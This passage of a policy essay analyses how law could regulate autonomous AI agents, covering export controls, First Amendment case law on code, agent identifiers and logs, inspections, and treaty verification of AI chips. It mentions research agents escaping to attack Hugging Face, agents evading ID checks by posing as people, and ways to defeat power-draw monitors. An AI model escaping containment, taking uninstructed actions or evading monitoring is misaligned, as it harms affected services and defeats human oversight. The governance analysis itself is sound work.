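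The bureau estimated that the extra paperwork would cost $2,520 a year, based on 170 applications at half an hour each and $30 an hour. One commenter called this a gross underestimate, though nobody supplied a better figure. The estimate leaves out the time companies spend working out whether they need a licence, which is probably the larger cost of a vague definition. A statute on agents would impose this cost on every firm that had to classify its software, including the many whose software was lawful.

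The corrected rule of 2021 itself needed correcting. It accidentally allowed exports of any controlled cybersecurity item to police in Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan for certain investigations, when the bureau had meant to allow only digital evidence. Exporters could also have avoided the ban on unauthorised use by adding encryption to a product, which would have moved it into another category with its own licence exception. The final rule prevented this by putting the same ban in both exceptions. If a law on agents had separate exemptions for security work and research, its drafters would likewise have to put the essential limits in both.

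Such exemptions would be necessary because security firms may use agents to attack their clients' networks, and safety researchers may need to build long-running agents to study how they misbehave. An exemption modelled on vulnerability disclosure would let a researcher discuss a dangerous agent with its developer, but perhaps not with a colleague at another university. One based on the system owner's authorisation would be more useful. It would have covered OpenAI's tests in July 2026 while the agents stayed on OpenAI's own systems, but not their attack on Hugging Face. It would not prevent such an escape, so it would also need conditions on how researchers contain their agents.

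### Harm to research and effects on spyware

Much of the evidence of harm is prediction. Microsoft expected the controls to slow the response to attacks and hold back new products, and nearly 300 commenters reacted to an American rule that never took effect in its 2015 form. Some concrete cases come from countries that moved faster. In 2015 Hewlett-Packard withdrew from Mobile Pwn2Own, a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo, because Japan's version of the controls was difficult to comply with. RCE Security gives a second-hand account of a fellow researcher who couldn't publish his dissertation in full because the definition was unclear.

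The number of such cases could be much higher, because a researcher who decides not to report a flaw usually tells nobody, so nobody connects the unfixed flaw to an export rule. Bratus and colleagues also compared the controls to a prior restraint on publication, a constitutional objection American courts had considered when the government restricted encryption software.

The controls had some effect on spyware companies. Italy revoked Hacking Team's general export licence in 2016, after leaked emails exposed its dealings with repressive governments. In 2023 German prosecutors charged four former FinFisher managers with selling surveillance software to Turkey without a licence. Neither government could have acted this way without a licensing requirement. But Italy had granted Hacking Team its licence, and Israel's defence ministry approved exports of Pegasus, NSO Group's phone spyware. A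 perfect definition would not have stopped those sales, because each government could identify the product and chose to allow its export.

If a treaty on agents let each country license its own developers, a government that wanted its companies to succeed could approve systems that its treaty partners considered prohibited. The partners would then need a way to challenge the licence, which the Wassenaar Arrangement doesn't provide.

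### Naming companies instead

In November 2021, two weeks after the interim rule, the Commerce Department added the Israeli spyware companies NSO Group and Candiru to its Entity List. American suppliers then needed a licence to send them goods, software or technology covered by US export rules. The department acted because it believed the companies had supplied spyware to governments that used it against journalists, activists and others. It didn't need to prove that Pegasus altered a standard execution path. In 2023 it listed Intellexa, a group of companies behind the spyware Predator, and in March 2024 the Treasury imposed financial sanctions on Intellexa's founder, an associate and five companies.

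Naming a company on the Entity List gives suppliers much clearer notice than a functional definition does, and it does not restrict unlisted researchers. But the government usually acts only after harm has occurred, and the owners can start another company under a new name. The list also restricts what a company can buy from American suppliers, not what it sells, so it is weaker against a company that needs little from them.

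A regulator could list AI developers, or particular agents, in the same way. This might work well for the most capable systems, since few companies can train them and those companies depend on a small number of chip and cloud suppliers. The scheduled assistant's firm would also not have to interpret a definition. But if an agent could cause irreversible harm the first time it ran, the regulator would have to list it before it had any record of misconduct, and would need some other test to decide which agents to list.

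## Would free-speech law in the United States protect agent software?

The First Amendment to the US Constitution forbids Congress and the states from passing laws "abridging the freedom of speech". In the 1990s, American academics used it to challenge earlier export rules on encryption software, arguing that publishing code is speech. Anyone charged with publishing, selling or running a prohibited agent would probably make the same argument. A court would first decide whether the First Amendment covers the activity. If it does, the government has to justify the law, but it can still win.

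### Three cases about code

Daniel Bernstein, a professor, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but export rules required him to get a licence first. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), Judge Betty Fletcher, writing for a 2–1 Ninth Circuit majority, held that the First Amendment covered his source code, the version of a program that people can read, because cryptographers used source code to state their ideas precisely and check each other's work. She left open whether it also covered object code, the version that a computer runs.

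Judge Fletcher found the rules unconstitutional because they made people get a licence before publishing, gave officials boundless discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. Judge T.G. Nelson dissented, arguing that the basic function of encryption source code is to control computers. According to Internet Library, the judge whose vote gave Fletcher a majority also saw merit in the dissent.

The decision is famous but binds no court. It stood for less than five months before Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it so that a larger panel could rehear the case. The rehearing never took place, because the dispute had become moot. Courts in California, where several leading AI developers are headquartered, therefore can't treat it as settled law.

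Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption code on his website to show how computers work. Export officials let him export a printed book chapter containing such code but required a licence for the electronic version. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Chief Judge Boyce Martin of the Sixth Circuit compared source code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. On this view, the First Amendment covers all source code, and what the code does matters only when the government tries to justify a restriction. The court didn't rule on whether the government's restriction was justified. It sent the case back to the trial court because the government had changed the rules. The decision is still binding in Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee.

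The third case offers a government more support for restricting agent software. Eric Corley had posted a program that unlocks the encryption on DVDs, and film studios obtained an injunction under a federal law that bans trafficking in such tools. In *Universal v. Corley* (2001), Judge Jon Newman upheld the injunction for the Second Circuit, whose rulings bind federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. He accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through source code or object code. But Congress had restricted the program because it could make a computer decrypt a film, and he held that this capability is not speech.

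Under *Corley*, a programmer's instruction to a computer is never speech, and a brief human act along the way doesn't change that. The Second Circuit had taken a similar approach a year earlier in *Vartuli*, a case about software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The seller advised customers to follow the software's signals without second-guessing them. An agent whose user approves every step without reading it is much like that software.

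### The gun-file case

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for making guns on a 3D printer. A 2018 New Jersey law makes it a crime to give such files to anyone in the state who isn't a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers digital instructions that "may be used to program" a printer to make a gun or gun parts.

In February 2026, Judge Cheryl Krause rejected the company's challenge for the Third Circuit in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*. She held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that whoever claims its protection must show that the restricted use communicates ideas. She also rejected the comparison with a musical score because, she reasoned, playing music is always expressive, while code can carry out a task without expressing anything. She said courts should consider the type of code, its purpose, how people use it,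 who is communicating with whom, and what, if anything, it communicates.

Krause did not decide whether gun files are speech. The company had described its files too vaguely for her to tell which ones the law restricted, and its list included text files about firearms legislation. It had also turned down a chance to add detail. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the decision improves technology companies' chances of protection, depending on how expressive judges find their code. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, a law-journal analysis, calls the ruling "a new test and a new obstacle".

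Josh Blackman (2020), one of the company's lawyers, had made a broader case for it in *The Right to Code and Share Arms*. He argued that electronic information is speech, and stressed that the company was defending the sharing of files, not the printing of guns. Krause replied that the Supreme Court has never protected information as such. She noted that courts treat aeronautical charts as products, like compasses, although the charts are full of information.

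The law may change again soon. In its petition to the Supreme Court, Defense Distributed (2026) argues that the Third Circuit's test conflicts with those of other appeals courts. The Court's docket for *Defense Distributed v. Jennifer Davenport, Attorney General of New Jersey* (2026) lists New Jersey's brief in opposition on 25 November, but no decision yet on whether to hear the case. The Court asked for a response after the state declined to give one, which suggests some interest but doesn't guarantee that it will take the case.

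### Which test would apply?

If the First Amendment covers an activity, the outcome depends heavily on which test the court applies.

| What the law restricts | What the government has to show |
|---|---|
| Conduct that expresses nothing | A rational reason for the law |
| Speech or expressive conduct, whatever its content | An important aim unrelated to suppressing ideas, and not much more restriction of speech than the aim requires |
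| Speech because of its content | A compelling aim that no less restrictive law would achieve |
| Publication without official permission | An exceptional justification, and usually definite criteria, a quick decision and prompt review by a court |

Lawyers call the second test intermediate scrutiny and the third strict scrutiny. A rule of the last kind is a prior restraint, because it stops people before they speak instead of punishing them afterwards. A legislature that wanted to prevent the use of agents could choose among four laws, and courts would probably apply a different test to each.

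**A ban on running an agent** is the easiest to defend. The scheduled assistant sends up to 4,320 commands a day to its firm's own machines, and under *Corley* those commands are not speech. An operator whose agent researched and published a newsletter would have a better claim. In that case a court would probably apply the test from *United States v. O'Brien* (1968), in which the Supreme Court upheld a conviction for burning a draft card. The government's aim of keeping a working draft system was unrelated to the protester's message, and a limit on actions without human approval is equally unrelated to anyone's message. But a ban on agents "that seek to influence public opinion" would single out a type of speech and face strict scrutiny.

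The government would also need evidence that the danger is real. The attack on Hugging Face is good evidence that agents can do serious damage nobody ordered, but much weaker evidence of a permanent loss of control. A judge might therefore accept a ban on agents that can reach outside systems but doubt a broader one.

The cases about Tornado Cash also suggest that the government has a stronger case when it acts against running a service. Tornado Cash is software that mixes people's cryptocurrency to make it harder to trace. The US Treasury sanctioned it in 2022, and users sued, partly on free-speech grounds. The Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (2024) without deciding the speech question. It held that the sanctions law covers only property, and that the parts of the program nobody could alter or control were not property. In the criminal case against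 Roman Storm, one of the developers, the trial judge rejected a free-speech defence. In August 2025 a jury convicted him of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business but could not agree on two other charges. Given *Van Loon*, a statute aimed at an agent's owner may fail against software that nobody controls, so it would be safer to prohibit starting such an agent or keeping it running.

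**A ban on selling access to an agent** restricts a business, but customers may use the agent to write and to find information, so the company could probably raise their rights as well as its own. It would probably still lose. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court assumed that a law forcing the app's sale or closure in the United States needed First Amendment review, applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law. Millions of Americans spoke through TikTok, while a ban on unsupervised agents would leave people with chatbots and supervised agents. The comparison is imperfect because the Court relied on the risk that China would collect Americans' data, and a domestic AI company could say that no foreign government was involved.

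**A ban on publishing scaffold code** would be much more vulnerable. Programmers read, discuss and adapt scaffolds, so *Junger* would cover them. In the Third Circuit, a developer would have to show an expressive use, which should be easy for a researcher whose paper depends on the code and harder for a company that posts an installer. The government would cite *Corley* and argue that it was restricting only the code's capacity to run a model unattended. But the program in *Corley* had one main function, whereas AutoGen can run a supervised assistant or an unsupervised agent, depending on a setting. Banning its publication would block much lawful work, and a ban on running agents would address the same danger with less effect on speech.

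Part of a scaffold is also plain English. An instruction such as "read the notes, choose the next task and continue until the project is finished" is both a command to a model and a sentence anyone can read. A capable model could write the rest of the scaffold from a blog post describing the loop. If the law covered that post, a court would almost certainly treat the law as a content-based restriction on speech.

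**A licence before publishing model weights** would be a prior restraint if the First Amendment covers weights, which courts have not settled. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein argued in 2024 that there is no general right to distribute weights, since people can't read them and publish them mainly for computers to run. But the court in *Corley* treated object code as covered when one programmer passes it to another. In *AI + 1A*, Bartholdi (2026) argues that companies make expressive choices when they select training data, set objectives and design guardrails, and compares these with the editorial choices of social-media companies, which the Supreme Court protected in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024).

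Rozenshtein seems to have the better argument about most releases. Even if a company chose its training data carefully, the model it publishes is still more functional than expressive. But researchers examine weights to learn how networks behave, and a team that released a small model so others could check its findings would have a good claim under Krause's test. A licensing law could exempt such releases, at least for models too weak to be dangerous.

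If the First Amendment does cover weights, a licensing law should avoid the faults of the licensing rules in Bernstein's case. It would need to give the agency definite criteria and a deadline, and give applicants a quick route to court. The deadline might be the hardest part, since METR took 11 weeks to examine Anthropic's data on one question. The Supreme Court has been more lenient with permits that don't depend on what people say, such as those for large gatherings in Chicago's parks. It might treat a licence based only on training compute with similar leniency.

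The government's best argument for blocking publication in advance is that nobody can recall model weights once others have copied them. A federal judge accepted a similar argument in 1979, when he temporarily stopped *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after others published similar information, so no appeals court ruled on it.

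### Are the outputs speech?

The best-known ruling on AI output, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, concerned a chatbot. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, a heavy user of Character.AI, died by suicide. The company argued that the chatbot's words were speech that its users had a right to receive. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, Garcia replied that the company had to show an intention behind the words, and that a machine without cognition has no intentions.

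In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She allowed the company to assert its users' rights, much as the Supreme Court had let a beer vendor challenge a drinking-age law on behalf of young male customers. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had compared the chatbot to characters in video games, which the First Amendment protects, but had not explained how they were alike.

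Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* (2025) highlighted the words "at this stage". The Tech Justice Law Project went too far when it said that the outputs were not protected because they lacked human intention, since Conway had left that question open. *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025), from the free-speech group FIRE, asked for a prompt appeal and warned that early decisions about a new medium can become the default for decades. The parties announced a settlement in January 2026, so no higher court ruled on whether the outputs were protected.

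Other courts haven't settled the question either. Davis+Gilbert's *Are AI Chatbots Protected by the First Amendment?* contrasts *Garcia* with a Georgia state ruling that suggested chatbot output could be expressive. Families of people killed in the 2025 shooting at Florida State University have sued OpenAI. One widow says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack and that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Capriel, 2026, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). On 25 November, Mathur-Ashton (2026) reported in *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail* that OpenAI had asked the court to dismiss the amended suits.

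Scholars disagree about whether the First Amendment protects AI output. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson argued in 2023 that it generally does, because even though a program has no rights, people have a right to read what it produces and to use it in their own speech. Peter Salib argues that outputs are not protected speech, because nobody chooses to communicate the particular output a system produces. A middle view, published on Verfassungsblog in 2025, is that the First Amendment may protect some outputs but not all.

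The best reason for some protection, given by the digital-rights group EFF, is that the government could otherwise ban chatbots that criticise it. Such a ban would suppress an idea whether or not anyone intended the chatbot's exact words, while a limit on unattended actions would not. New York was allowed to limit the volume of concerts in Central Park although music is speech, and by similar reasoning a state could limit how long an agent runs between approvals even if its reports are speech.

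The dispute also matters less for agents because much of their output is not for people to read. Comet places an order by operating a shop's website. The scheduled assistant sends its commands to machines, and only its notes and proposed code changes might have a human reader. If Volokh and his co-authors are right, the firm might have a right to read those proposals, but that right would not imply that the assistant may delete files without approval.

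### Prison terms and unclear words

A criminal law has to be clear even if it restricts no speech. Under the Constitution's guarantee of due process, a statute is void for vagueness if an ordinary person can't tell what it forbids, or if it has so few standards that it invites discriminatory enforcement. The law doesn't have to make every case easy. In the gun-file case, the plaintiffs argued that "may be used" was vague because one programmer can use a file that is useless to another. Krause replied that the question was whether the file could program a printer to make a gun or its parts, a factual question that a jury can decide. If the evidence is doubtful, the requirement of proof beyond a reasonable doubt protects the defendant.

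A limit of 50 actions would probably pass this test if the statute defined an action. A ban on "an unreasonable degree of autonomy" might well fail, because two juries could agree on every fact about the scheduled assistant and still disagree about whether it was illegal.

A clear law can still be too broad. A ban on "any software that may be used to run an agent" is fairly easy to understand, but it would cover the scheduler on almost every server. If such a ban prohibited a substantial amount of protected speech, a court could strike it down under the separate doctrine of overbreadth.

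Courts expect more precision from a law when breaking it could send someone to prison. They also expect it when a law restricts speech, because people who are unsure what is banned tend to avoid lawful speech too. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court considered a federal law that made it a crime, punishable by up to two years in prison, to send minors "indecent" material online. The Court struck down that provision, partly because its undefined terms and criminal penalties could silence lawful speakers. A ban on publishing agent code would raise the same concerns more strongly if it carried the 20-year sentences in the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

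California's new law on companion chatbots, SB 1119, has both clear and vague terms. FIRE's *California’s new chatbot law has a free speech problem* explains that the law restricts "excessive praise or flattery" toward minors. The law also requires default settings that turn off the chatbot's memory of past conversations and limit use to one hour at a time. A developer can program the one-hour limit but has to guess what a court will consider excessive. FIRE also objects that the law restricts speech, and removing the vague words would not resolve that objection.

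If a regulator offered to classify agents in advance, as ATF does for guns, it would have to keep the procedure voluntary for published code. Requiring developers to get a ruling before they publish would amount to licensing, and courts would review that requirement as a prior restraint.

### The European approach

In Europe, less would depend on whether code is speech. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to receive and impart information. Governments may restrict that freedom through a law with foreseeable effects, if the restriction is necessary and proportionate to a listed aim such as public safety. A court could assume that Article 10 covers a scaffold and decide the case on whether the ban is necessary and proportionate. The Convention doesn't forbid prior restraints as such, but the European Court of Human Rights examines them with particular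 care.

Article 7 of the Convention forbids punishment without a sufficiently clear law. The Court has accepted that a law can be clear enough even if people need a lawyer to understand it, especially when it regulates a profession. A technical definition of an agent might therefore be easier to defend against an AI company than against a hobbyist.

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises the freedom to conduct a business, so a company could challenge an EU ban on running an agent even if the agent expresses nothing. A court would then ask whether the ban was proportionate. In the United States, where companies mostly lack this protection, the same ban would generally need only a rational reason.

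## Who could tell which side of the line a system is on?

A court can apply a clear definition only if somebody has evidence of what the system did, and for an agent that evidence is usually spread among several companies. Chan, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Visibility into AI Agents*, examined what the various parties can observe. The company that runs the model can see everything that goes in and comes out, while an outside service sees only the requests it receives. For the scheduled assistant, the evidence would divide roughly like this:

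| Party | What it can see | What it can't see | What an inspection could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's provider | Every prompt, including the notes, and every reply | What the commands did, unless the scaffold reports the results | The firm's code and plans |
| Cloud host | A program that starts every ten minutes, and how much computing power it uses | The goal, unless the host reads the customer's files | Everything stored on the rented machine |
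| Operator | The notes, timer, permissions, commands and approvals | How the model reached its decisions | Trade secrets and staff records |
| Websites and services | Requests from the assistant's account | Its activity elsewhere, and perhaps that it is an agent at all | Customers' purchases and messages |

The provider might not keep what it sees, because many providers promise business customers that they won't store prompts. Google, which made a version of this promise, still kept logs for 72 hours when Chan and colleagues wrote. Those logs would cover 432 wakings of the assistant but only three days of a project that might last a year.

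A provider can also check activity as it happens, without storing anything. This works for a clear rule, such as a cap on use, but a goal that lasts for months doesn't show up in any single moment. Chan and colleagues suggest that logs could record how long an agent has run, whether it reads and writes an external memory, and how much computing power it has used. Those three facts would be good evidence of persistence, and a provider could store them without keeping the firm's code.

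Hosts raise a larger privacy problem. A few companies dominate cloud computing, so Chan and colleagues warn that monitoring their customers would amount to monitoring much of society. They would give investigators no more detail than necessary, starting with statistics and identifying a user only after investigators show a need.

### Identifiers and registries

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes giving an ID to each "instance" of a system, roughly one chat session. The ID contains a unique string and attributes such as safety documents, past incidents and links to other instances. The provider issues the ID and sends it with each request to an outside service. A digital signature shows who issued the ID, and a second cryptographic link ties the ID to a particular output, so that a fraudster can't attach a reputable agent's ID to another agent.

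In their example, an agent run by a swindler creates several others, perhaps at different providers, to make scam calls. The telephone company stores each calling agent's ID with the record of the call. When victims complain, the police follow the links from the callers to the original agent and its user. Without IDs, the police could probably trace internet addresses, but more slowly.

The scheduled assistant is harder to follow because each run starts a new session, which would give it 144 IDs a day. Chan and colleagues would let a session keep its ID when a user reloads it, but the assistant's scaffold pastes the notes into a new session instead. The researchers concede that copying text this way leaves the sessions unlinked, and that a provider could link them only by comparing the contents of a user's sessions, which is more invasive.

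Linking agents to their operators would help. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) compares this to a car's licence plate, which lets an authorised investigator identify the owner without revealing the owner's name to the public. The paper also proposes certificates stating, for example, which tools an agent can use and how much autonomy its operator has authorised. Services could also provide a separate interface for agents and require an ID to use it. Faster access might encourage its use. If Comet had used such an interface, Amazon would not have had to guess which visitors were Comet.

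A certificate is only as reliable as the organization that issues it. Chan and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without doing any checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were less trustworthy than those without. A law that let providers vouch for their own agents could have the same result.

They leave open whether there should be a public registry of agents. *AICID* (2026) describes a working prototype for one narrow group, AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. Each record must include at least an identifier, the agent's name and type, the underlying model, the human operator and the published work. An inspector could learn from this whom to question, but not the agent's permissions, memory or running time.

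*Binding Agent ID* (2025) goes further with a prototype that checks the operator's identity biometrically and produces a cryptographic proof that the agent is running the registered code and configuration. If a regulator checked those proofs, the assistant's firm couldn't quietly raise the cap from 30 commands to 3,000. The firm could still put a new goal in the notes, unless the registration also covered the notes.

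### What NIST did in 2026

NIST, which would write the standards under the Stop Rogue AI Act, began an initiative on agent standards in February. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI, 2026) says the initiative includes research on agents' security and identity. In a concept paper the same month, NIST asked whether an agent's identity should persist or belong to a single task, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*. The answer could determine whether an inspector sees one assistant working for a year or thousands of unrelated tasks.

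The paper received more than 600 responses, and on 27 October NIST published ten design principles based partly on them. Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises the principles. Each agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it, and only minimal, temporary access. The system should also record the agent's actions in a tamper-evident trail that the agent can't alter. NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle, and plans demonstrations and a practice guide.

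Companies can already use some methods of identifying agents. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey, explains that standards bodies mostly treat an agent like any other program on a company's network and give it a digital certificate. An agent's behaviour can't serve as identification, because the same prompt may lead to different actions each time.

On 16 October, NIST and two US security agencies also published voluntary practices for incidents during training and testing. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices define a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant "uninstructed" actions that compromise its operator's limits. That definition fits an escape like the one that reached Hugging Face. But an agent that obediently pursued its operator's goal for a year would never cause a control incident, so incident reports would not reveal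 it.

### From complaint to finding

Suppose a law prohibits running an agent for more than 30 days toward one goal unless a person reviews the work and decides it should continue. A website that distributes software components complains that one account has sent it requests every ten minutes, day and night, for three months.

The website can give the inspector the account name, the times and the internet address. These suggest a timer, but ordinary backup software also runs on timers. If the website had required an ID, the inspector would know at once that a model was involved and who provided it. Otherwise, the inspector can trace the address to the cloud host, which confirms that a customer's program starts at those times and stops within minutes. The host also names the firm, but it has never read the firm's files.

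The firm's payments lead the inspector to the model's provider, which deletes prompts after 72 hours. The prompts that remain all contain the notes, and the notes begin with the line "Goal: replace the billing system". That is strong evidence of a goal, but it doesn't prove how long the assistant has pursued it. For that, the inspector needs the firm's own records:

- the timer's settings and history, which show that no person started each session
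- the scaffold's standing instructions, because the goal may be there instead of in the notes
- every saved version of the notes, with dates, to show that one session's plan became the next session's work
- prompts and replies from sessions throughout the period, to show that the model acted on the notes
- a log of commands that the assistant couldn't edit, since the notes contain only its own account of its work
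- approval records that show who approved what, what they had in front of them and whether they set a new task

The earliest saved notes are 11 weeks old and contain the same goal. The firm replies that its staff approved several code changes every day. The approval records show that the staff saw only the proposed changes, and nobody had opened the notes since the first week. The inspector therefore finds that the firm broke the law. If a manager had read the notes every Monday and decided whether the project should continue, the same software would have been lawful.

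The case could easily have collapsed, because many programs overwrite a notes file instead of saving each version, and a firm that expected trouble could delete whatever records remained. The law would have to require operators to keep these records before anyone complained. That would be a real burden on small firms, although software can do most of the record-keeping. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) points out that agents, unlike human employees, can be designed to record their activities automatically.

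An inspector who read only the code would have found the timer and the notes file, but wouldn't have known what the notes said or whether anyone read them. The inspector also didn't need to test the model's abilities, and such tests would have been much less reliable than reading the records.

### An open model on a private machine

If the firm had downloaded a free model and run it on its own computers, there would be no provider or host to question. NIST sees a similar difficulty inside companies. Agents that run on a local machine under a user's own account are hard to track in a central register, according to @IT's *ヒューマン・イン・ザ・ループ万能説崩壊 NISTが提唱するAIエージェント運用のあるべき姿*, a Japanese report on a NIST post from August.

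Websites and other services could also check. In their paper on visibility, Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and other services could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source. An agent might get around this by posing as a person, if necessary with a forged, stolen or borrowed ID. But the steps that would make a private agent hard to stop, such as renting computers, opening accounts and moving money, all involve companies that can check their customers. Each company would see only one of those steps, so somebody would have to combine their reports.

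Such checks would also affect people who don't use agents. Every customer might have to prove they are human, and losing anonymity can endanger whistleblowers. Chan and colleagues recommend limiting ID requirements to services with a large effect on the world, such as those that handle big payments or contact people.

Authorities can still enforce the law against the operator. Police with a warrant could seize the machine, which might contain the model, the notes and the timer. Chan and colleagues propose that courts consider identifiers and logs when deciding the liability of people who run their own agents. A legislature could go further and require courts to presume fault if an operator had kept no logs. It could also regulate the model's publisher before release, subject to the constitutional limits on licensing publication. None of these measures would detect an agent that worked on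 its owner's files and never contacted anyone.

### What one state could verify in another

A treaty partner has fewer powers than a domestic inspector and more reason to expect deception. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide verification into checking that declared uses of AI chips are compliant and checking that there are no undeclared uses. They describe six sources of evidence: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They think these could eventually give states confidence in each other's compliance, but many of the technical tools still need to be built or thoroughly tested.

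Counting chips is the easier part because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that one company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and three companies make the special memory those chips need. Inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored site. Chips already sold are harder to track. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced AI chips to their owners but located the sites of only 15%. Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 high-end chips, but an agent like the scheduled assistant needs far fewer. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that enforcement would fail first at finding small hidden sites, and they leave consumer chips out of their analysis.

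Knowing where a chip is also doesn't show what it is doing. The best results so far are in distinguishing training a model from running one (inference). In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the power draw of a single chip and distinguished training, inference and other computing with 97% accuracy. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) built a monitor that recorded the electrical signature of permitted work and flagged anything that departed from it. It caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, with one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

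A determined state could still defeat these methods. Adding 90 seconds of training to the 28 minutes of recordings that set Kimpson's alarm threshold raised no alarm and stopped the monitor from detecting one kind of hidden training. Harmless computing can also be made to look like training. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026), every classifier misidentified five kinds of harmless computing as training at least 97% of the time.

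Even perfect versions of these tools could not distinguish agents from chatbots, as a treaty on agents would require. Both run by inference, and Kimpson's monitor treats all inference as permitted. A chip produces the words of a poem and the words of a command to transfer money in the same way. Chan and colleagues note that providers may even process requests from different instances together on one chip. The difference appears only when a scaffold carries out the command, and the scaffold may be in a third country. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that researchers haven't yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference.

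Digital receipts are more promising. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes hardware that could issue them, certifying which model ran and whether a particular automated oversight program had checked its use. A treaty could require a program that counts commands, and each state could use the receipts to verify that the other was running it. Baker and colleagues think chip features and data interception might allow checks even on deployments small enough to fall within a power meter's margin of error.

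But these tools would have access to the most sensitive material in the building, including model weights, customers' conversations and perhaps military plans. Baker and colleagues therefore propose that devices vetted by both sides analyse the data confidentially. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military sites, so that inspectors are less likely to learn other secrets.

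Even with receipts, the first state would see 144 short, compliant sessions a day from the scheduled assistant. To learn that the sessions served one goal, it would need the notes file and the approval records, which are on the firm's computers, not in the data centre. A treaty would have to either give foreign inspectors access to ordinary businesses or rely on each government to investigate its own.
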